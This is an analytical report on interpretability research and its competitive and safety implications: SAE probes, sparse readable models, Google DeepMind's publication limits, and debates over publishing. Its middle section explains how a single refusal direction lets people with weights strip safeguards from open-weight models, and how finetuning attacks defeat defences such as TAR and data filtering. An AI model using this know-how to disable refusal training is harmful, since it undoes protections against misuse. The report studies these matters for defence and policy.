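The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They tested five ordinary kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B, along with SAE probes that read the 16 or 128 features that best separated the two classes. For each task, they picked the method that was most accurate on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another. They did this first with only the ordinary probes, then with the SAE probes added. Using separate examples prevents a method from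 winning just because researchers tried many versions and reported the luckiest.

With plenty of good data, an SAE probe performed best in the selection round for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average result on the test examples. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class up to 19 times as common as the other, or giving up to half the examples random labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. They often did worse than a simple linear probe when the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance in language. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

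Readable labels did help in some cases. One SAE probe, trained to detect the phrase "living room", relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment. Dropping the features that another language model judged least relevant improved the probe slightly on the changed examples. The researchers had also hoped that SAEs would be good at exposing faulty datasets, but they found they could get the same results with ordinary methods.

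According to Peng and colleagues, the probes are weak because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a probe that reads its features starts with less information than one that reads the activations. They also report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response to such findings.

They argue that SAEs are poor at acting on concepts a researcher can name in advance but good at finding concepts nobody had thought of. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. It matters for competition because most engineering work on efficiency falls into the first group, where the engineer already knows the goal and can measure progress towards it. An unexpected discovery about why a model fails could be worth more to a rival, but controlled tests for discoveries are hard to design.

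### The price of a readable model

OpenAI has tested a different approach, training a model to be interpretable from the start. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its function easier to trace.

The models learned to write Python, and the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit that closes a quoted string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string.

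The sparse models are easier to read, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think some of this waste is avoidable, but that such models will probably never match ordinary ones in efficiency or reach frontier capability. A rival short of chips would therefore have good reason not to copy the method.

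The sparse models did lead to one discovery about ordinary ones. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Knowledge of this kind might help someone repair a model or attack one. Gao and colleagues suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3 to look for more mechanisms that the two kinds of model share.

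### What a rival would need

A rival could use every technique in these experiments on its own model after reading the paper. Pruning and quantization require some example questions and the weights of the model being compressed, and the SAE method for reasoning requires access to the model being improved. None requires information about another developer's model. Withholding SAEs or feature lists for a closed model would therefore not prevent anyone from making these gains, but withholding the methods might delay them.

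Another developer's artefacts would be of little use here, because an SAE works only in the coordinates of the model whose activations it was trained on. Wang and colleagues' method needs a source and a target with the same architecture and size. Artefacts do carry over between closely related models. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on a basic Qwen model, and these raised the score of DeepSeek's Qwen-derived model to 47.5% without further training. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found that Google's SAEs for Gemma remained usable after Wanda had removed half of a model's weights. A rival that builds on an open-weight model could save some work by downloading SAEs for it, but the saving is modest, because Wang and colleagues got better results from an SAE they trained themselves, at a total cost of about a dollar.

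All the models in these comparisons are open-weight or experimental, and the largest have 32 billion parameters. Nobody has published a controlled test showing that these methods improve a frontier model. A leading developer could run such a test privately and would have little commercial reason to announce a success.

Only the steering experiment suggests a way to use another developer's model. A rival with access to a stronger reasoning model's activations could try to steer its own base model the same way. But it would need those activations for every token, and anyone with that much access could probably run the stronger model instead.

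## Refusal findings and the safeguards of open-weight models

An interpretability finding can do harm without revealing anything about a developer's architecture, data or methods. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and research on how refusal works inside a model may help people disable it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal in the chat models studied depended largely on a single internal direction, so someone with a model's weights could weaken its refusals.

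### Which models the finding exposes

Only open-weight models are directly exposed, because a customer who uses a closed model through an API cannot read or change its activations. The study found a general weakness of safety training that appeared in every model family tested, although Arditi and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models. It revealed no company's secret, because the models came from several American and Chinese developers and anyone could already download them.

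Closed models could still be affected indirectly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to find flaws in an open-weight model and exploit them in a similar closed one. If a closed model's weights were stolen, the model would be as exposed as an open-weight one, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

A competing developer gains almost nothing from the finding, since it already decides what its models refuse. A rival state with capable engineers gains only slightly more, because it could retrain a downloaded model anyway. The finding probably most helps people with less skill and money.

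Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had different directions but shared a core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 research that separated a model's recognition that a request is harmful from its refusal to answer. The recognition can survive an attack that suppresses the refusal. The developer of a closed model could use this to build a detector for harmful requests, but anyone running an open-weight model could turn the detector off.

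### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers knew in 2023 that a small amount of finetuning could undo safety training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) responded with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They assume an attacker who has the weights and can run, say, 500 steps of finetuning, where a step is one update to the weights. They do not try to stop anyone with nearly the resources needed for pretraining, who could train a new model without safeguards.

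TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The researchers repeatedly simulate a finetuning attack of 64 steps, measure how much of the safeguard survives, and adjust the original weights so that similar attacks will work less well. For weights θ, they minimise

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

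The first term is large when the simulated attacks succeed. The second is large when the model loses ordinary abilities, and it includes a penalty for changing the model's activations on harmless text. The two λs set the weight of each term.

The choice of the first term mattered a lot. When the researchers tried to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Training the model to keep its probabilities spread over many possible next tokens in the hazardous text worked throughout the simulated attack.

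Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 different attacks. They measured the results with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of specialist knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Guessing scores 25%, so a successful defence keeps the score near that level. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that alters how a model represents a subject internally. All figures are percentages.

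| Subject | Score with no defence | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 / 64.9 | 28.1 / 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 / 46.0 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 / 42.2 | 23.6 / 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

RMU hid the knowledge only until someone attacked the model, while TAR kept most of it hidden even after an attack. But TAR lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusal. After tampering, harmful test prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

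TAR has not performed well in other researchers' tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites two later studies in which it resisted finetuning poorly and made models less fluent. The problem is common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of finetuning examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when someone else attacks them. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such claims comparable by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

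### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried instead to stop models from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on biological subjects that could be misused and some without it.

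Their filter checks each document against a list of terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining text, go straight into the training set. A small classifier checks the rest and rejects those it classifies as too close to the hazardous subject. A news story that mentions a pathogen once would pass immediately, while a school biology chapter might go to the classifier and pass there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest version had no classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms.

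The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but first had to fix the test because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and another that did not present the choices together.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They also resisted finetuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on a harmful subject. It wore off quickly even when the researchers finetuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an innocent user might. The same finetuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous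 subject.

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data does not repair the weakness that Arditi and colleagues found. Someone can still remove the model's refusals, but the model then has much less dangerous information to give. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, from propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, some of the resulting models were easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

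That protection fails if the user supplies the information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both finetuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it themselves.

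Even 10,000 steps is a modest barrier, since the attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than compute. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous material could be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of that material an attacker would need. The experiments also covered only proxy knowledge, in fairly small models without chat training.

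There is some doubt about why the filtered models resisted tampering for so long. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in different coordinates without changing its outputs. The unfiltered model then recovered the hazardous knowledge more slowly than the strictly filtered one, although the rewriting had removed no information. Slow recovery therefore does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, and part of filtering's advantage may come from how the weights happen to be arranged.

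### More precise filters

Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). The strictest version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. General benchmarks showed no damage, but they might miss a loss in a narrow field such as vaccine research.

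Researchers have proposed several ways to improve on this:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, which should save the harmless parts of a mixed text.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* describes methods that direct hazardous knowledge into chosen parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. Some of these methods still work when developers have labelled only half of the harmful examples.
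- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the data and also train the model, during pretraining, to predict the unwanted text badly. They used medical text as a harmless test case. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as many finetuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

The last result is promising, but the method's inventors tested it on a small model with their own attacks, and TAR also looked strong when its inventors tested it.

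### What developers have adopted

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after malicious finetuning. Developers may have done more than they reported.

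The evidence from gpt-oss is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI used some of the new defences and reported that maliciously finetuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective. Both could be true, since the model may not have been capable enough to reach the threshold even without effective filtering.

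The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed models, and that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. It estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a capability that worries the developer of a closed model today could soon appear in a model people can download. It also warns that nobody has good evidence of how well technical defences work against real attackers.

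The same report states that filtering out harmful examples can prevent malicious finetuning "10 times more effectively" than later defences, but may also affect useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar figure. Both figures appear to come from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, so they are probably not independent evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

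### Whether to publish a weakness nobody can recall

Arditi and colleagues defend publishing their finding on the grounds that people could already remove safeguards from open-weight models by finetuning. They accept that the finding made this slightly easier, but argue that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They also think policymakers need to know how fragile the safeguards are, because the risk will grow as models improve. A government that believed refusal training was secure might approve the release of a model it would otherwise have restricted.

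The case against publication is that it reduced the skill and effort needed for misuse, and that developers could not protect models already in circulation. OpenAI could change its API after Carlini and colleagues warned it of their extraction attack, but a developer cannot repair a model that people have already downloaded. It can strengthen its next release, but the old one remains available with the same flaw.

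Casper and colleagues report that people have finetuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so there is clearly demand for such models. We can't tell from this count how much the refusal finding contributed, since finetuning was possible without it. But even a small contribution could matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one approach to judging a release, which is to estimate its marginal risk, or how much it adds to existing dangers. The report calls this complex in practice and warns that many small increases can add up to a large one. The same reasoning applies to a series of papers that each make misuse slightly easier.

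The benefit to defenders is also hard to measure. *Minionese* describes the refusal finding as the basis for later defences as well as attacks. However, the two best-known defences, by Tamirisa and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, responded to research on finetuning attacks, and neither paper cites Arditi and colleagues. Publishing weaknesses has clearly led to better defences, but these two would probably exist without the refusal finding.

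Published attacks also help people discover which defences fail. Outside researchers found TAR's weaknesses by attacking it, and Casper and colleagues argue that the field needs openness about methods and tests as well as weights. Researchers can be open without releasing everything. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, released their models and filtering code but withheld the text they had filtered out. Researchers who find a weakness in refusal could similarly report that a safeguard fails, and how badly, without publishing a ready-made way to defeat it. This would do little to stop experts, but defeating the safeguard would remain somewhat difficult for everyone else.

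## What developers say about publishing and what they hold back

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI usually announce their interpretability research on their own websites, often with a few sentences about why they are sharing it. These statements are weak evidence of a company's motives, since any company would choose reasons that reflect well on it. But each reason implies something about what the company should release. A company that wants outside researchers to speed up the work should release tools they can use, and one that wants them to check its claims should release whatever the checks require. Comparing a company's stated reasons with its releases gives some idea of which reasons it acts on.

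### The reasons developers give

The most common reason developers give for publishing is that outsiders will speed up the work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI models. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged academics, independent researchers and other companies to join in, and noted that much of the research needs little computing power.

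A month later, Anthropic released code for drawing attribution graphs "so that anyone can build on our research" (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It also posted graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI says it hopes its paper will make it easier for researchers to train large autoencoders. Google DeepMind similarly speaks of accelerating the community's work in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

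This reason is believable because some of the work is too expensive for most outsiders, including most universities. Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B itself, not counting one part of the compute used to train that model. For the second version, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company stored about 110 petabytes of data. Anthropic, a competitor, has already benefited by using transcoders that Google had trained to draw its graphs for Google's Gemma model.

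Developers also want the safety benefits to spread. In 2024, Google DeepMind hoped that outside researchers would develop better safeguards against invented facts and deception by autonomous AI agents. In 2025, it also hoped they would audit such agents, and it released tools for the chat versions of its models so that researchers could study jailbreaks and refusals. Amodei wants competitors to benefit directly. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on interpretability, and proposed a law requiring companies to disclose how they use it to test models before release, partly so that companies could learn from each other.

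Helping outsiders check a company's claims is a less prominent reason for publishing. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had no good way to check whether its interpretations of features were valid, which seems like a strong argument for letting others try. Publishing a method allows some checking. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and tested whether they recovered the known mechanism behind a simple number-comparison task. This tested Anthropic's method, but it can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

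The companies clearly recruit through what they publish, although they rarely give recruitment as a reason for publishing. In his essay, Amodei advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and made a particular appeal to neuroscientists. Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, has published papers since December 2021, along with exercises and informal recorded talks that could help train newcomers. Members of Anthropic's Fellows programme led the 2025 circuit-tracing project, so releasing the code also gave them a public record of their work.

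As for reputation, Google DeepMind wanted to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Google would gain from this even if no competitor learned anything, because researchers who use Gemma find its faults and build tools for it without Google paying them. Competition may also affect when developers publish. Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted that OpenAI announced its GPT-4 features a few weeks after Anthropic had announced a similar result for Claude 3 Sonnet, and that two of the OpenAI paper's authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the previous month. OpenAI may have hurried the paper out because of either event, or the paper may simply have been ready.

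Sometimes a company explains why it does the research but gives no reason for publishing it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that interpretability can improve oversight and give early warning of unsafe behaviour. These would be good reasons to do the work even if OpenAI kept all of it private.

### Commercial advantage and help for competitors

In his essay, Amodei also made a commercial argument that is in some tension with sharing. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value an explanation for each decision. He gave mortgage lending as an example of a field where the law can require explanations. He said competitors who didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage should invest more in interpretability themselves.

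It's not obvious how Anthropic's advantage would last if it publishes its methods. The methods may matter less commercially than the tools a company makes with them. A bank that uses Claude would need explanations of Claude's decisions, and to provide them Anthropic would need transcoders or similar tools trained on Claude. Competitors who had read every paper about the method still couldn't offer this service. Anthropic could then publish its methods freely and keep the tools for its commercial models private, as it has done so far.

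None of the three companies' announcements discusses capability externalities, the possibility that a finding will help someone build a more capable model. Amodei comes closest when he writes that faster interpretability research, along with transparency laws and chip export controls, has "few meaningful downsides". By then the designers of H3 had already credited Anthropic's research on induction heads with helping them find a weakness in a competing architecture. The gain from H3 was probably modest, so he may be right, but he gives no argument for the claim. The clearest public acknowledgement that openness has a drawback comes from Templeton and colleagues, who say they left out architectural details for "safety and competitive reasons". Their remark is about leakage, not whether the findings themselves could help a rival.

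Anthropic may well have weighed these risks in private. Amodei does recommend that developers be very hesitant to train production models directly on features or circuits. He is concerned that if a model is trained to look good under inspection, the inspection is no longer an independent check, much as an exam is worthless if students have practised on the answers. Developers that follow this advice would also give up one way of using interpretability to improve their products. A competitor that cared only about performance would have less reason to follow the recommendation.

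Amodei supports restricting exports of AI chips to China. He thinks well-enforced controls could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. He proposes no similar restriction on interpretability research, which anyone in China can read. The two positions are consistent if interpretability findings do little to make models cheaper or more capable. But a published finding that halved the cost of training, for example, would undo some of what the chip controls are meant to achieve. No published test has shown a gain that large for a frontier model.

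### What they released, and for which models

The table lists the main releases since 2024 and separates what developers shared for models outsiders can run from what they shared for their own closed models.

| Date | Developer | For open-weight or research models | For closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small | Paper and feature viewer for GPT-4 |
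| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | SAEs for Gemma 2, a research tool called Mishax | – |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Papers cover an 18-layer research model | Papers and feature pages for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Code for attribution graphs, with examples from Gemma and Llama | – |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Paper on small sparse models | – |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | SAEs and transcoders for every size of Gemma 3 | – |
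| 2026 | Alibaba | SAEs for seven Qwen models | – |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | – | Paper on Claude models up to Opus 4.6 |

None of these releases includes the weights of an SAE or transcoder for a closed model. Outsiders get working tools for models they can download, but for closed models they get written findings, sometimes with feature pages. Google DeepMind has built its largest releases around Gemma, its free open-weight model family, and neither version of Gemma Scope covers its commercial Gemini models.

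These releases fit well with the aim of speeding up outside research. An SAE for a closed model would be of limited use to most outsiders, because they couldn't record the activations it takes as input. Researchers could experiment with Google's SAEs for Gemma straight away. The pattern is not clear evidence of secrecy, because a developer with no competitors might also focus on tools for open-weight models.

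They fit the aim of checking claims much less well. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its experiments on Haiku, and OpenAI let people browse GPT-4's features but not test whether changing a feature had the expected effect. A developer could make such checks possible without releasing any weights by running outside researchers' experiments for them and returning the results. None of the companies has offered this in its announcements.

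The evidence is mixed on whether publishing spreads safety benefits, as developers intend. Other developers can use the published methods on their own models. But Google DeepMind describes the access Gemma Scope 2 provides as crucial for safety problems "that only arise in larger, modern LLMs", and the largest model the tool covers has 27 billion parameters. Outsiders can't use it to study a problem that appears only in Gemini.

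Like the American companies, Alibaba has released SAEs for models whose weights are already public. Outsiders can run its Qwen-Scope SAEs but can't retrain them from scratch, because the training data is private. Each SAE keeps a fixed number of features active at a time, a design that OpenAI had scaled up to GPT-4 in 2024, and American researchers can now use Qwen-Scope. Researchers in each country thus benefit from the other's openness, though we can't tell from this who gains more.

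### How long the releases took

OpenAI published its GPT-4 features about 15 months after it released the model in March 2023. Anthropic's three studies of how Claude carries out tasks each came out roughly three to five months after the newest public model they covered. Code has tended to follow a published method more quickly. The code for attribution graphs came out two months after the two papers that Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* described when they appeared. The gap was about a month for OpenAI's sparse models, if HyperAI Super Neural's *How OpenAI’s Circuit Sparsity Makes Large Language Model Reasoning Transparent* is right that OpenAI released one with 0.4 billion parameters in December 2025.

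Tools for Anthropic's newer methods are also appearing on public sites. In 2026, the menu above Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope* (2024) listed the Jacobian lens as a new tool. Anthropic's researchers used the lens to read silent reasoning in Claude, and anyone can now try the method on other models.

These gaps are hard to interpret because they include the time needed to do the research. If a team spends three months on experiments and two on writing and internal review, its paper will appear five months after the model even if the company wants to publish as soon as possible. Detecting deliberate delay requires knowing when the paper was ready, and companies don't normally publish that date.

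### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

The evidence of deliberate delay is more direct at Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether. These outlets were all summarising the same newspaper article, so they don't confirm each other.

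DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. According to ITdaily, it responded that it still shares a lot of research with academics. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group. In the other account, DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

Some of the papers that Google DeepMind reportedly held back contained sensitive information about Gemini, and keeping those private would protect the company from competitors. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also describes withheld research in which Google's models did worse than others, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither kind would tell a rival much about how to build a better model, and ITdaily explains that the company wanted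 to avoid seeming hostile to competitors. At least part of the reported secrecy therefore seems to have been about the company's image.

Researchers use interpretability to look for a model's faults. A study showing that Gemini recognises safety tests, for example, could embarrass Google without revealing anything about the model's architecture or training. If a developer blocked such a study, outsiders usually wouldn't know it existed, and those who did might assume the developer was guarding technical secrets.

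Google also has an unusually good reason to worry about giving away technical ideas. Its researchers developed the transformer, but the company was slow to profit from it, as Sherwood News points out. OpenAI and others built their products on the same design. This history might make Google's executives want to review every paper carefully, although most interpretability findings are far less valuable than the transformer.

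None of these accounts describes rules specific to interpretability. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 more than eight months after the newspaper's report, and it covers larger models than the first version and includes more kinds of tool. So the tighter rules didn't stop the company from releasing interpretability artefacts for its open-weight models. They may have stopped papers about Gemini, but it's impossible to tell from the published record, which would look the same if nobody had written any.

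Outsiders criticised the change. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for science, told The Next Web that researchers across industries would have less access to DeepMind's work. She doubted that DeepMind would now so readily release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Her company probably benefits from open research, so she has an interest in the question, but her concern is reasonable.

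### Secrecy and staff in 2026

The signs of change in 2026 come from remarks by executives and staff, and no written policy on interpretability accompanied them. In January, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said commercial pressure meant some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes him calling this a shame but understandable. Hassabis was talking about AI research in general. He also said the decline in open research was one of the things slowing AI down, and thought slower progress might be good because society has a lot to work out first.

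Other people in the industry doubt that secrecy slows anything. Staff at leading AI companies tended to tell Albergotti that researchers change employers so often that the companies might as well publish. If they are right, a developer that withholds an interpretability method gains little protection from competitors who can hire its staff. It might gain more against a company in a rival state, assuming that fewer people move between the two companies. In that case, publishing would help the foreign company more than a domestic one, which would soon have learned the method anyway. Hassabis evidently thinks that secrecy has a larger effect, but he did not give a figure.

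Restrictions on publishing can also cause researchers to leave and spread the knowledge the restrictions were meant to protect. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that the new rules directly caused some people to leave DeepMind. In August, Fortune (2026) reported further departures. Some DeepMind researchers thought that the focus on improving and selling Gemini was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted them. The three current and two former employees Fortune interviewed also pointed to large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A less restrictive publication policy might keep some researchers who care about open science, but it would probably do little to keep those leaving for money.

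## Researchers' arguments over whether to publish

Developers rarely mention capability externalities when they announce interpretability research, but safety researchers argued about them openly in 2023, mainly on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss their work. Most asked whether publishing would speed up AI in general and paid little attention to which company or country would gain. They had few examples beyond H3 and Hyena, so much of the argument was prediction.

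### Judging each result separately

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023) favours publishing by default because alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is probably hard and will need many people. Publishing lets outsiders criticise and extend the work, and helps newcomers find jobs and funding. The default holds unless a result advances capabilities more than alignment.

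According to the post, a finding might improve a model directly or give engineers an idea, as induction heads did for H3. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development. For example, an engineer who could look inside a model to see whether it had learned a concept would need fewer rounds of finetuning.

The post's two authors conclude that no single rule fits all interpretability work. They rate the risk roughly as follows:

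| Kind of work | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic insight into how networks work | higher | could change architectures or training |
| Detection methods, such as probes | lower | usually has no major wider implications |
| More evidence for a known finding, such as another circuit | very low | adds little that is new |

Some researchers recommend releasing work in stages. They would first share a risky result with a few trusted people in a private document. Safer work can go on a forum where many readers care about alignment, then to a public preprint archive, and finally to a conference. They advise caution by default because nobody can withdraw an idea once it is online. They also expect a few results to have most of the impact, so five harmless publications would not show that a major one was safe.

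Only a private document would keep a result from a rival. Anyone can read a forum post, and one by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, spread widely after he described it on Twitter.

### Soares's closed network

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made a stronger case for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). His argument has three premises:

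1. A better understanding of AI systems could help researchers make them significantly more capable.
2. If interpretability succeeds well enough to matter for safety, it will start to produce such improvements before it makes AI safe.
3. Sharing those insights publicly would probably do more harm than good.

He concludes that researchers will have to start working privately before they reach that point. He proposes a network across organisations whose members share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance frontier capabilities.

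Soares did not want to close the field immediately, because he guessed that it was not yet near any dangerous insight and thought that secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. He conceded that sharing insights less widely has "real research costs", and he thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

The network would depend on its members keeping their promises. One commenter on Soares's post suggested non-disclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and a private forum, and accepted that these would slow research down. A contributor to the April post, signing as Lucius, made similar suggestions but noted that little of the necessary infrastructure existed. The risk of a leak also grows with the network's size. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of leaking an important result in a given year, the chance of no leak that year is only 37%. Still,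 a leak after two years would mean a two-year delay, which could be worthwhile.

Stephen Casper, another contributor to the April post, suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Nanda agreed that choosing the right research matters more than deciding what to publish. Avoiding risky work would avoid the difficulties of secrecy, but it doesn't answer Soares's argument. If his second premise is right, the research most needed for safety will eventually become risky, and not doing it would leave the safety problem unsolved.

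### The argument from numbers

One commenter on the April post argued that publishing must help safety catch up because so few people work on interpretability and so many work on capabilities. If a paper saves five researchers a year of work each, that is 5% of the year's effort in a field of 100 people but only 0.05% in a field of 10,000.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Because capabilities research is easier and employs more people, he expected capabilities researchers to make the most use of any finding that helped both capabilities and safety. Another commenter pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that one more way to improve a model may hardly matter if there are already many easy ones, while a field with almost no workable methods could gain a lot from its first.

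The imbalance is therefore a good reason to publish findings that capability engineers would soon have made themselves or could easily do without, but a much weaker reason to publish findings they would otherwise have missed for years.

Secrecy could also mean that the fastest progress comes from teams that share everything and assume that safety needs no special effort. As one commenter on Soares's post pointed out, the people most likely to withhold their work are those who worry about the risks.

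### Tools that improve through use

Another commenter on Soares's post thought that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. He saw it as partly tool-building, and tools improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. His examples were cars, guns and PyTorch, a machine learning library. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily five years on.

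This argument is persuasive for software and collections of SAEs. Anthropic's use of Google's transcoders depended on Google releasing them. The argument is less persuasive for an idea that a reader could understand from one page and apply the same day. Soares wanted to restrict insights that could significantly advance capabilities, so a developer could follow his advice and still publish most of its tools.

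### Whether alignment and capabilities need the same knowledge

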